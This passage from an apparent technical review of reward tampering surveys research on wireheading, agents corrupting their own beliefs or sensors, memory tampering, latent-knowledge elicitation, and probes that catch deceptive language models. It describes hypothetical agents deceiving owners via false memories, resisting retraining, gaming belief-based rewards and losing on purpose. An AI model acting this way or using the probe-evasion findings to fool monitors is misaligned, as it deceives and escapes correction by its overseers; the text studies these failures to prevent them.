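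If the robot cleans, the room ends up clean with probability 0.92. If it writes "certainly dirty" into its memory and waits for the owner, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96. Current-model evaluation therefore favours writing the false belief, because doing so makes a clean room more likely. The robot is not deceived when it makes this plan, but the plan deceives its owner and leaves the robot with a false belief afterwards.

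The same could happen in any system whose operators read its beliefs and act on them. The stored beliefs can then affect the rest of the world through the operators, and the diagrams behind Claims 8 and 9 omit that causal path.

### The price of each design

A TI-considering agent protects its model from accidents, but it may also resist its designers' attempts to correct that model. Suppose the robot's model mistakes a brown rug for dirt, and engineers want to retrain it. The robot predicts that after retraining it would leave the rug alone. Under its present model, that means leaving dirt on the floor, so the robot has a reason to avoid the engineers.

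The robot might lose this reason to resist if its present model also predicted that the engineers were usually right about such things. Even judged by that model, the retrained robot would then seem better at telling rugs from dirt. Whether the agent resists therefore depends on both its scoring rule and what it believes about the source of the change.

The realistic agent in the 2016 paper has similar faults. It will resist a correction to a badly specified utility function. If its designers want its utility function to change as it learns, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Because random exploration usually lowers its expected utility, it may also remove any routine that makes it explore, even when it needs to explore to discover that its model is wrong.

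A TI-ignoring agent would not avoid the engineers, but it would plan as if retraining would not change what it wants. If they were due to retrain it tonight, it might still spend the afternoon fetching a steam cleaner for the rug, assuming it would still want to clean the rug tomorrow.

It can also damage itself through indifference. Suppose the robot has time to clean twice, and after each attempt gets a reward equal to the true probability that the room is clean. It can reach the dirt by two equally long routes, but on one it would brush against a loose cable, which would set its stored belief to "certainly clean". It would still finish its first attempt, but would then see no reason to make a second.

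| Route | Score from a TI-ignoring planner | Score from a TI-considering planner |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.92 + 0.992 = 1.912 | 0.92 + 0.992 = 1.912 |
| Past the cable | 0.92 + 0.992 = 1.912 | 0.92 + 0.92 = 1.84 |

The TI-considering robot takes the safe route. The TI-ignoring robot expects to clean a second time whatever happens to its memory, so it rates the two routes equally and may take either. Claim 9 holds in this example because the TI-ignoring robot has no motive to corrupt its belief, although it could still do so.

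Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. In principle, designers could also treat the reward function and the predictive model differently, so that an agent plans for changes in one and ignores changes in the other.

### Do ordinary learning algorithms behave like either kind?

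Q-learning and SARSA are two standard algorithms that learn a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move this value towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here *r* is the reward just received and *s′* is the new state. The Q-learning target uses the next action that the agent currently estimates to be best, while SARSA uses the next action the agent actually takes. If something regularly makes the agent take a different action in a certain place, SARSA's estimates can come to reflect this, but Q-learning still calculates its target as if the agent will take the action it estimates to be best.

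Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some variants of SARSA may naturally be TI-considering and Q-learning TI-ignoring. The algorithms resemble those designs only in how they predict their later actions. In both formulas, *r* is whatever reward the robot receives. If the robot overwrites its belief and the reward program then gives it a reward of 1, either algorithm will learn that overwriting is valuable. In their usual form, neither uses current-model evaluation, and a belief-based reward does not change that. The designers would have to add a planner that scores imagined futures with the present model, or recompute each reward with a copy of the model that the robot cannot reach.

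Normal learning does not count as self-modification in the 2016 theorems. Q-learning changes which action the agent prefers in a given state, but a fixed rule still determines the agent's next action from its history. In the 2016 paper's terms, the agent follows a single policy throughout. The agent would modify itself only if it changed the rule, for example by editing its own code.

### When the world changes the memory

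Current-model evaluation removes a reason for the robot to falsify its own beliefs, but it does not correct a belief that something else has falsified. If a fault sets the stored probability of "clean" to exactly 1, the probability of "dirty" is 0. Bayes' rule multiplies that 0 by the chance of each new picture, so it stays 0. As long as the robot's model gives each picture some chance of appearing in a clean room, no amount of visible dirt can change this belief, and the robot's "present model" remains false.

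In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could at least detect such changes. In their model, the agent cannot edit its memory directly, but the environment supplies the agent's entire recorded history at every step and may alter it.

An agent can sometimes prove that a record is false by checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions after the recorded observations. However, an environment can alter the memory any number of times without this check detecting it. For example, it could let ten accurate steps accumulate, delete the last five, change the last remaining observation, and repeat. After 1,000 steps, it would have tampered with the memory 100 times and the agent would remember only about 500 steps, but every recorded action would still be one the agent would have chosen.

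A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but an environment could replace the history with a false one of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue, without full proofs, that an environment could fool a prediction-seeking or reward-seeking agent this way infinitely often. In some environments, these agents eventually behave so predictably that the environment can calculate what they would have done in a past that never happened. A knowledge-seeking agent is less predictable, and Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could fool it only a finite number of times. They admit that this argument has a gap, because some simple transformation of a true history might produce a convincing false one.

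Encryption is not a general solution, because the agent could encrypt its records only in environments that let it change its own memory.

Orseau and Ring's proof that an agent may have to act partly at random uses a simple environment in which the agent can press one of two buttons. The environment records which button the agent presses on the second step, and from then on gives a reward of 1 only when the agent presses the other button. After every unrewarded press, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it presses the same button forever and never gets a reward. An agent that chooses by coin toss gets an average reward of 0.5 per step.

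An agent that knew its memory could be wrong might treat the memory's contents as evidence. Suppose the cleaning robot starts with a 0.2 probability that the room is clean and finds a stored "no dirt" report. An honest "no dirt" report appears with probability 0.9 in a clean room and 0.2 in a dirty one, so if the robot were sure the report was honest, its belief would rise to 0.53. If there is an even chance that something wrote "no dirt" whether or not the room was clean, the belief should rise only to 0.28.

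The robot in this example knows how often reports are false and when its history began. Orseau and Ring's agent knows neither, nor even how many steps it has taken. For an agent that only observes, they define the probability of finding itself with memory *m* as

$$\rho^{*}(m) = \sum_{q} w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,U(q)_t = m} \gamma_t$$

Each possible world *q* has a prior weight *w<sub>q</sub>*. The inner sum covers every step *t* at which that world would produce the memory *m*, weighted by γ<sub>t</sub>, which is larger for earlier steps. Γ is the sum of all the γ<sub>t</sub>. A world that always produces the same memory gives that memory probability 1. If a world produces every possible memory once, each memory gets very little probability.

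The calculation becomes circular for an agent that acts. To choose its next action, the agent has to predict what it will do with its next memory. That later self will not know its past either, and will have to work out which earlier memories and choices could have led to the memory it has. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by averaging over all the action sequences the agent could have taken, whether or not it would have chosen them. They suspect there may be "no perfect, canonical way" to assign the probabilities.

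## Reading the state of the world out of a belief state

Even if the cleaning robot updates its beliefs correctly and never edits them, its reward function still has to compute from those beliefs whether the room is clean. This can fail because the goal refers to the robot's sensors, because the reward function misinterprets the belief state, or because the belief state contains nothing about the dirt.

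### Goals that depend on the sensors

As with Hibbard's agents, a goal about the world prevents self-delusion only if it does not depend on the agent's sensors. An appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise by splitting each state *s* into two parts. The delusion *d<sub>s</sub>* describes what the agent has done to its sensors, and the inner state *š* is everything else, including the dirt on the floor.

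Everitt and Hutter call a utility function "inner state based" if changing the delusion never changes the utility. Let *B*(*s* | *a*) be the probability that the agent gives to state *s* after action *a*. Their Theorem 22 is that for such a function, the value of an action is

$$V_u(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u(s) = \sum_{\check{s}} B(\check{s} \mid a)\,u(\check{s})$$

The proof takes one step. For a given inner state, every possible delusion has the same utility, so adding their probabilities together removes the delusion from the calculation.

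Example 23 in the same appendix is a utility function that strongly favours self-delusion:

$$u^{\mathrm{RL}}(s) = d_s\big(u'(s)\big)$$

Here *u′* scores the world, but the agent cares about the score after the delusion has changed it. If the robot can install a delusion that turns every score into 0, installing it has the highest possible value, however dirty the floor is.

A utility function that satisfies Theorem 22, like Hibbard's utility functions, does not penalise self-delusion. The agent in the model acts only once, so it never needs its camera again. A robot choosing between covering its lens and doing nothing might therefore do either.

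Designers may fail to exclude the sensors completely. Theorem 25 covers the case where a delusion can change the utility by at most a small amount ε. The value of each action is then within ε of what it would be if only the inner state counted, so the agent would give up at most ε of real utility to tamper. Suppose the robot loses 1 unit of utility if the room is dirty, and its first two passes of the brush raise the probability of a clean room to 0.92 and then to 0.992. With ε = 0.05, the robot would not skip the second pass to tamper, but it might skip a third, which would add less than 0.01.

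Everitt and Hutter suggest one way to keep ε small. If the state is a long string of bits, the utility function can apply the same scoring rule to every short stretch and add up the results. The sensors would then affect only a few of the many terms. This works only if the string is laid out roughly like the real world, the designers value all parts of the world about equally, and the delusion occupies only a small part of the string. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether these assumptions are plausible and whether such a construction is necessary.

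### Beliefs that the reward function misreads

To write a utility function of the inner state, designers have to know which part of the agent's state describes the floor. But a belief state is not always labelled. Everitt and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that it can be the internal state of a recurrent neural network, a set of numbers that the network carries from each step to the next.

The same reward function would have given opposite rewards to the two models that stored the same 90% confidence as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). That error came from replacing the model. But Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent can also seek out beliefs that the function misreads while the model stays the same.

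Suppose the robot's belief state consists of the probabilities that the floor is clean, that there is dirt on the floor, and that there is dirt under the rug. The robot never lifted the rug during testing, so the third probability was always 0 and the engineers ignored it. They set the reward to 1 minus the second probability. The robot can sweep the dirt under the rug, correctly believe that the dirt is there, and collect the full reward of 1, because its belief state is then (0, 0, 1).

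Current-model evaluation does not help in this example, because the robot has not tampered with its senses or beliefs. Its current model correctly predicts that the dirt will be under the rug, and its current reward function gives that prediction the maximum reward.

According to Everitt and colleagues, if the agent has no motive to change its predictive model, the relationship between states of the world and belief states remains stable, which makes the beliefs interpretable "at least in principle". The engineers could eventually find out what the third number means. However, they would have to correctly interpret every belief state the robot can reach, including those that never came up in testing.

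### When the model changes its concepts

An agent that keeps learning may replace its model with a better one that has different states. If its goal refers to states of the old model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. One of the paper's examples is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects.

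Rewards based on observations avoid this problem, because the agent's inputs stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects that solution because the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the agent may manipulate it.

The alternative is to translate. Let *U*<sub>0</sub> be the utility function for the old states, and let φ(*s*<sub>0</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>) be the extent to which the new state *s*<sub>1</sub> corresponds to the old state *s*<sub>0</sub>, with the numbers for each new state adding up to 1. The new utility function is

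$$U_1(s_1) = \sum_{s_0} \phi(s_0 \mid s_1)\,U_0(s_0)$$

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation in the opposite direction and chooses the pair that best lets each model simulate the other. A good pair makes both models predict similar effects for each action and similar sensor readings.

In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found several ways to match the new positions to the old ones. The best one matched the new right end to the old right end, so the agent's goal survived. It split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions.

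The right end is an easy goal to translate because the agent can see when it is there. If the goal had been the second position from the left, the same translation would have given the new second position a utility of 1 and the new middle position 0.503. The method does not determine whether the designers would agree with these utilities.

Sensor tampering makes the translation harder. Suppose the robot's old model had only two states, "clean" and "dirty", and its new model adds a third, in which the room is dirty and a photograph of a clean floor is taped over the lens. (This example is not de Blanc's.) The new state produces the same pictures as the old "clean" state, so the part of the method that matches sensor readings would favour translating it as "clean". The part that matches the effects of actions could correct this, but only if the robot has an action, such as removing the photograph,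 that has different effects in the two states.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones.

### Facts that the belief state leaves out

A belief state summarises the agent's past actions and observations, so it cannot contain facts that they do not reveal. How the agent learns its model can restrict the belief state further. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations favours tracking progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress.

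They illustrate this with a gridworld in which an agent has to push diamonds into a goal area but can see only four nearby tiles. Each time it visits a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays in the same position there as the agent moves. If it tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear. An agent whose reward is based on observations does best by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area.

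The agent can always clear its view, so its later observations may depend on where the real diamonds are, and a good predictor has to store their positions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that some belief-based reward function would make the agent do its task in this world. If the fakes filled the view permanently, the agent would see the same thing wherever the real diamonds were, and the predictor could discard their positions without losing accuracy.

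Designers can reduce this problem by rewarding the robot only when its belief state makes it clear that the task is complete. The robot would then have to produce evidence that the room was clean, so this approach works only if such evidence is available.

Any task that a belief-based reward can capture can also be captured by a reward based on the full history, because the belief state contains no information that the history lacks. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward can always prevent tampering with the reward function's input by rewarding the agent only for as long as it follows that policy. In the gridworld, the reward function could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops. But designers who knew the right steps in advance could program them directly. The advantage of a belief state is that it gathers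 what the agent knows about the world in one place, though this helps only if someone can read it.

### Asking a predictor what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to read such a model when its sensors may be wrong. The Alignment Research Center announced the report in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

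In their example, an AI operates a vault with many sensors and machines to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. The AI then carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

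To forecast the resulting video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose to train a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can supply the right answers only for simple situations. Two very different reporters would give those answers:

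- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

Both would answer every training question correctly and get the same score. If the people who wrote the answers made any mistakes, the human simulator would score higher because it would reproduce them. But after a theft that the camera missed, the simulator would report that the diamond was safe.

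Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails. The table lists four of their proposals.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Let one person secretly tamper and then write the answers | People who only watched the video would get some answers wrong | It could reason from the video more thoroughly than the watchers do, but with the same human concepts |
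| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding | People could label more complicated plans | The predictor may learn facts that would cost far more to explain to people |
| Penalise complicated reporters | A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, translating it could be more complicated still |
| Penalise reporters that use late steps of the forecast | The predictor may work out the theft before it works out the video | It could answer "safe" as soon as it was clear that nobody would notice a theft |

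These are arguments about what could happen, not reports of trained systems that failed. The 2021 report leaves the problem unsolved. It focuses especially on "ontology identification", the case where the predictor reasons clearly but with unfamiliar concepts. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether this case made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Two probes that agree until the model lies

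Researchers have since tested simple reporters, usually probes, on language models. A probe is a small classifier used to read a fact from the numbers inside a network. A common measure of its accuracy is AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true case than to a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round has an AUROC of 0.

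*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) measured an ambiguity much like the one between the translator and the simulator. Language models received a secret bit and had to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these cases could be detecting either one.

A version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards gave the rival false answers in every test. On those tests, probes trained only on ally cases had an average AUROC of 0.006 as truth detectors, meaning they almost always ranked false cases above true ones. Probes trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same internal data, so the model still represented the true bit and the ally-only probes had decoded it incorrectly.

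Designers could not fix this by always reversing the probe, because in two other models, which gave the rival the same answer whatever the bit was, the probe trained on ally cases scored 0.815 and 0.969 without reversal. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on new ally cases but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival cases. One had been fitted to the prompt in use and the other to a different prompt.

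Jayabahu's successful probes had about twice as much training data, including correct labels for cases where the model should lie. Designers worried about undetected tampering would not have such labels. The prompt also stated the secret bit outright, so the probes may have read a stored copy of the input instead of something the model had worked out.

Further training can also change how a model represents truth, as in de Blanc's crises. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on five types of true and false statement. Probes trained on one type worked well on another, but they failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. They detected it much better in base models than in chat models, which had received further training. Probes trained on all the types together did well, so the types shared a common signal, but finding it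 required examples of every type.

### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into a dataset of short Python programs. In each program, a "robber" and a "protector" change a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements then check the list's shine, hardness and printed description. In one example, the robber removes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks to always pass.

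The training data had 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements indicated that the diamond was present when it was gone. The detectors had no labels identifying these programs. Their task was to score programs with a real diamond higher than those in which the diamond only appeared to be present.

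Four techniques did better than the simple baselines on this dataset, but the paper is inconsistent about how much better. They came close to a probe trained on the correct answers according to its summary table, but not according to its main text. On a second dataset, of stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors, the best technique was to look for signs that the measurements disagreed with one another, though it was still far from perfect. Probes trained on the trusted stories alone scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to score fake successes higher than real ones. On a third dataset, about whether computer programs were correct, no technique came close to a detector trained on the correct answers.

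Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The best probes recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those the probes were trained on. A method that looked for unusual internal activity detected the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95.

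Part of that last result may have come from the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used sixteen names each for truthful and untruthful characters instead of one, and tested the detectors on names they had not seen. On all but one dataset, a standard detector did no better than before, and often much worse. The best method averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked on all models and tasks.

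*MechELK* (2026) reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. That could be useful for spot checks, but a reward function has to meet a higher standard, because an agent with a belief-based reward would have a reason to look for cases that the probe misreads. In the tests by Roger and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues, the researchers chose the deceptive cases, and no agent gained anything by finding errors in the probe.

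### Training on easy cases

The first proposal in the 2021 report was to train a reporter on questions that people can answer and hope that it would also answer harder ones honestly. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach along with methods that use no correct answers. None of the methods was reliably accurate when the data contained a feature more prominent to the model than truth.

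In one test, for instance, models received correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, along with a character who agreed with one of the solutions at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. In another test, on whether politicians' statements were true, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

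A related failure occurs when the model has no reason to consider the relevant concept. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers pretended to prefer poems that mentioned the sun and asked a model to label the better poem in each pair, without telling it about the preference. Its labels were no better than random guesses.

Tampering would probably also be rare in the data that designers have. Canavan and colleagues imitated this with sets of computer commands in which at least 99% were safe, and tested whether each method could pick out the malicious ones. No method that learned from these sets had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on separate, easy examples reached 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a small one. The researchers could measure these failures because they had the correct answers for the test cases. They warn that without such answers, a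 method's failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

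## Learning a goal about the world from a reward signal that can be corrupted

A belief-based reward requires someone to write a rule that identifies the goal in the agent's beliefs. If nobody can write that rule, the agent has to learn the goal from a signal that it may be able to corrupt. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about what its designers want and tries to bring that about instead of maximizing the reward.

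### Reward as evidence

The model has a single step. The agent takes an action *a*, which leads to a state *s*. A person with the utility function *u*\* looks at the state and sends the inner reward *ř* = *u*\*(*s*). The agent sees only the observed reward *r* = *d<sub>s</sub>*(*ř*), where the delusion function *d<sub>s</sub>* describes what the agent has done to its reward sensor. If the agent has not tampered with the sensor, the observed reward equals the inner reward.

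The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- *B* predicts events. *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of observing reward *r* there, including the effects of any tampering.
- *C* describes what the person might want. It gives each candidate utility function *u* a prior probability *C*(*u*). It also implies a prediction of reward, *C*(*r* | *s*), which is the combined probability of all the candidates that give state *s* the utility *r*.

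The designers have to make *B* and *C* agree whenever the sensor is intact. Tampering changes *B* but not *C*. If a chess program fixes its sensor at 1, *B* predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while *C* still depends on how many candidates classify the position as a win.

After observing a reward, the agent discards every candidate that predicted a different one:

$$C(u \mid s,r) = \frac{C(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{C(r \mid s)}$$

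The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false.

### Losing on purpose

An agent that learns this way still has an incentive to wirehead. Every remaining candidate utility function assigns the state a utility equal to the observed reward, so the agent's expected utility equals its expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that can reach a neutral or losing position and can install any delusion. The program considers two utility functions, and *u*<sub>1</sub> is the true one.

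| Candidate | Prior probability | Utility of the neutral position | Utility of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*<sub>1</sub> | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| *u*<sub>2</sub> | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The neutral position has a utility of 0 under both candidates. If the program instead loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will become certain of *u*<sub>2</sub>, because only *u*<sub>2</sub> gives a losing position a utility of 1. This plan therefore has a value of 1, so the program prefers to lose. It correctly believes that it has lost, but by fixing the sensor it has created evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy.

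### A rule that removes the incentive

Everitt and Hutter's solution is to allow an action only if *B* and *C* predict the same rewards in every state it could lead to:

$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \ \text{ for every } r$$

The agent then chooses the allowed action with the highest value:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} \Big( \sum_{r} B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s,r) \Big)\, u(s)$$

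The proof that this agent has no incentive to wirehead takes three steps:

1. The part in large brackets is the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give to *u* after it sees its reward. For an allowed action, *C*(*r* | *s*) can replace *B*(*r* | *s*). It then cancels the denominator in the formula for *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*), which leaves the sum over *r* of *C*(*u*)[*u*(*s*) = *r*].
2. Each candidate gives a state exactly one utility, so [*u*(*s*) = *r*] equals 1 for a single value of *r*. The sum is therefore just *C*(*u*).
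3. The value of the action becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} C(u)\,u(s)$$

This value no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent can raise it only by reaching better states. As with Hibbard's utility functions, this helps only if the candidates do not assign utility to the state of the sensor.

The second step is to apply conservation of expected evidence to goals. Everitt and Hutter compare a self-deluding agent to someone who looks for milk in a fridge while holding up a picture of milk.

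Designers could build an agent that maximises the last formula directly, but it would never learn if *C*(*u*) stayed fixed. If *C*(*u*) did change, the agent would have a reason to prevent the change, so that its later selves kept its present goal. The agent with the rule has no such reason to avoid learning, because it scores actions by what it will believe after seeing the reward.

### Which delusions the rule allows

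In a second example, Everitt and Hutter write that the rule also lets the chess program install two harmless delusions, one that always reports 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. Checking these delusions against the definition gives a different answer. The table is for a program that predicts its observed reward by applying each delusion to the inner rewards it expects.

| Position | Sensor | *B*'s probabilities for −1, 0 and 1 | *C*'s probabilities for −1, 0 and 1 | Allowed? |
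|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Honest | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Neutral | Always 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Neutral | Swapped | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Neutral | Always 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | No |
| Losing | Honest | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | Yes |
| Losing | Always 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |
| Losing | Swapped | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |
| Losing | Always 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |

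Both delusions satisfy the rule only in the neutral position, where they have no effect. The paper's conclusion still holds, because losing with an accurate sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position, which is worth 0.

The swap would be harmful in the losing position, because the program would read the person's −1 as a 1 and conclude that it was supposed to lose. The rule excludes the swap only because the two priors differ. If each candidate had a prior of 1/2, *B* and *C* would agree about the swapped sensor, and the rule would allow the program to install it. But the program would have no incentive to do so, and Everitt and Hutter assume that a sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it.

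### The toy test

Everitt and Hutter also tested the agent in a toy model with one step and 20 states. Each state combines one of five inner states with one of four sensors: an accurate sensor, one that reverses the sign of the reward, one stuck at −3 and one stuck at 3. There are seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The agent can go straight to any state.

An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The agent with the rule chose among the allowed actions, which under most settings led only to states with an accurate sensor. The rule usually excluded even states with the reversed sensor, because the prior was not symmetrical.

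The agent with the rule calculated the priors *C*(*u*) from *B*, using two states that the researchers knew to be honest. In an honest state, the probability that *B* gives to a reward must equal the sum of the priors of the candidates that predict it, so these states give a set of linear equations. Two well-chosen states were enough to recover the priors of all ten candidates.

The test supports the algebra, but it doesn't show that an agent could learn good enough beliefs, because the researchers built *B* from a correct description of all four sensors.

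The rule may also be too strict for a real robot, because it requires exact agreement in every state that has any chance of occurring. If every action carried a one-in-a-million chance that the reward sensor would jam, the rule might forbid all of them. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action is always allowed. They leave open whether approximate agreement would be enough, and whether the result extends to more than one step.

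### Goals the agent cannot steer

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the agent cannot manipulate what it learns. The paper also mentions an algorithm that can manipulate what it learns. The algorithm earns reward when a user enters the right password, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password while supposedly asking for it.

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. One is *direct learning*, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and treats whatever the user says or does as evidence about it. According to Claim 4, the agent's only possible motive for influencing this evidence is to make it more informative. In the gridworld with the mistaken reward for rocks, such an agent would go straight to the user if it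 knew the user was trustworthy.

A *counterfactual* agent pursues the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. The safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. If the agent predicts that the user would then have told it to collect diamonds, it collects diamonds. According to Claim 5, the agent's only possible motive for influencing its actual reward function is to learn more about this hypothetical one. Both claims rest on causal diagrams and need assumptions like those for current-model evaluation.

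Wanting more information can still be dangerous, since an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. In direct learning, the agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's behaviour relates to it, and the designers have to specify that relationship. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent can learn how users update reward functions, but it may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

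Everitt and colleagues suggest safeguarding both designs by making the agent TI-ignoring about its learning process, so that it has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process if it causes problems.

### When the agent does not know what is corrupt

The rule in value reinforcement learning works because *B* correctly predicts what tampering does to the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that lack this knowledge. In its model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and an unknown corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one. The paper evaluates an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for that world.

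Suppose a house robot steps into the shower and the water shorts out its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The robot might suspect that this reward is false, but the reward for baking cakes might be false too. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the robot can learn nothing about true rewards from observed ones. The paper's impossibility theorem shows that every agent's worst-case regret is then at least half the worst possible regret.

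Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by limiting the number of corrupt states to *q*, letting the agent reach any state and stay there, and assuming that high true rewards are common. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that uses observed reward as evidence and maximises expected true reward. For some sets of possible worlds, both still have an average regret of 1 − 1/|*S*|, where |*S*| is the number of states. With 100 states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

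The agent that uses reward as evidence fails because it cannot find out which states are corrupt. It settles on the observed reward value that seems to best indicate a high true reward, but that value may occur only in a corrupt state. Treating reward as evidence therefore helps only if the agent knows something about how the evidence could be wrong.

### Feedback from several places

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so if a corrupt state gives a high reward, the agent has no other evidence to check it against. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" if the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in a different state. For instance, the house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it is good to stand in the shower.

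Suppose a robot can visit two rooms, at most one of which corrupts what it hears. In both rooms, it hears that room 1 is worth 0 and room 2 is worth 1. This must be true, because both rooms would have to be corrupt for it to be false. If the robot instead heard only about the room it was in, it would hear 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2. Either report could be corrupt, so the true values could also be 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

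If at most *q* places are corrupt, the agent's average regret falls to zero over time as long as it can learn about each state either from a place that is certainly safe or from more than 2*q* places. For example, if at most two places are corrupt, five are enough, because at least three of the five reports are correct.

Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human life could meet this condition, since an agent can hear them almost anywhere and they can describe any situation. They think careful human evaluations could too, if the agent receives them once it is back in a safe laboratory. But the argument works only if errors depend on where the agent receives the feedback, so it does not cover a human evaluator who makes the same mistake everywhere.

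Inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a person's actions, is a borderline case because actions mostly reveal preferences about nearby states. In one of the paper's examples, the agent always sees a person in room 2 choose the action for staying there. The person may like room 2, or the agent may be misreading someone who wants to leave. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the agent considers misreading less likely, it stays in room 2 forever, even if the person wanted to be in room 1.

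### Choosing at random among good options

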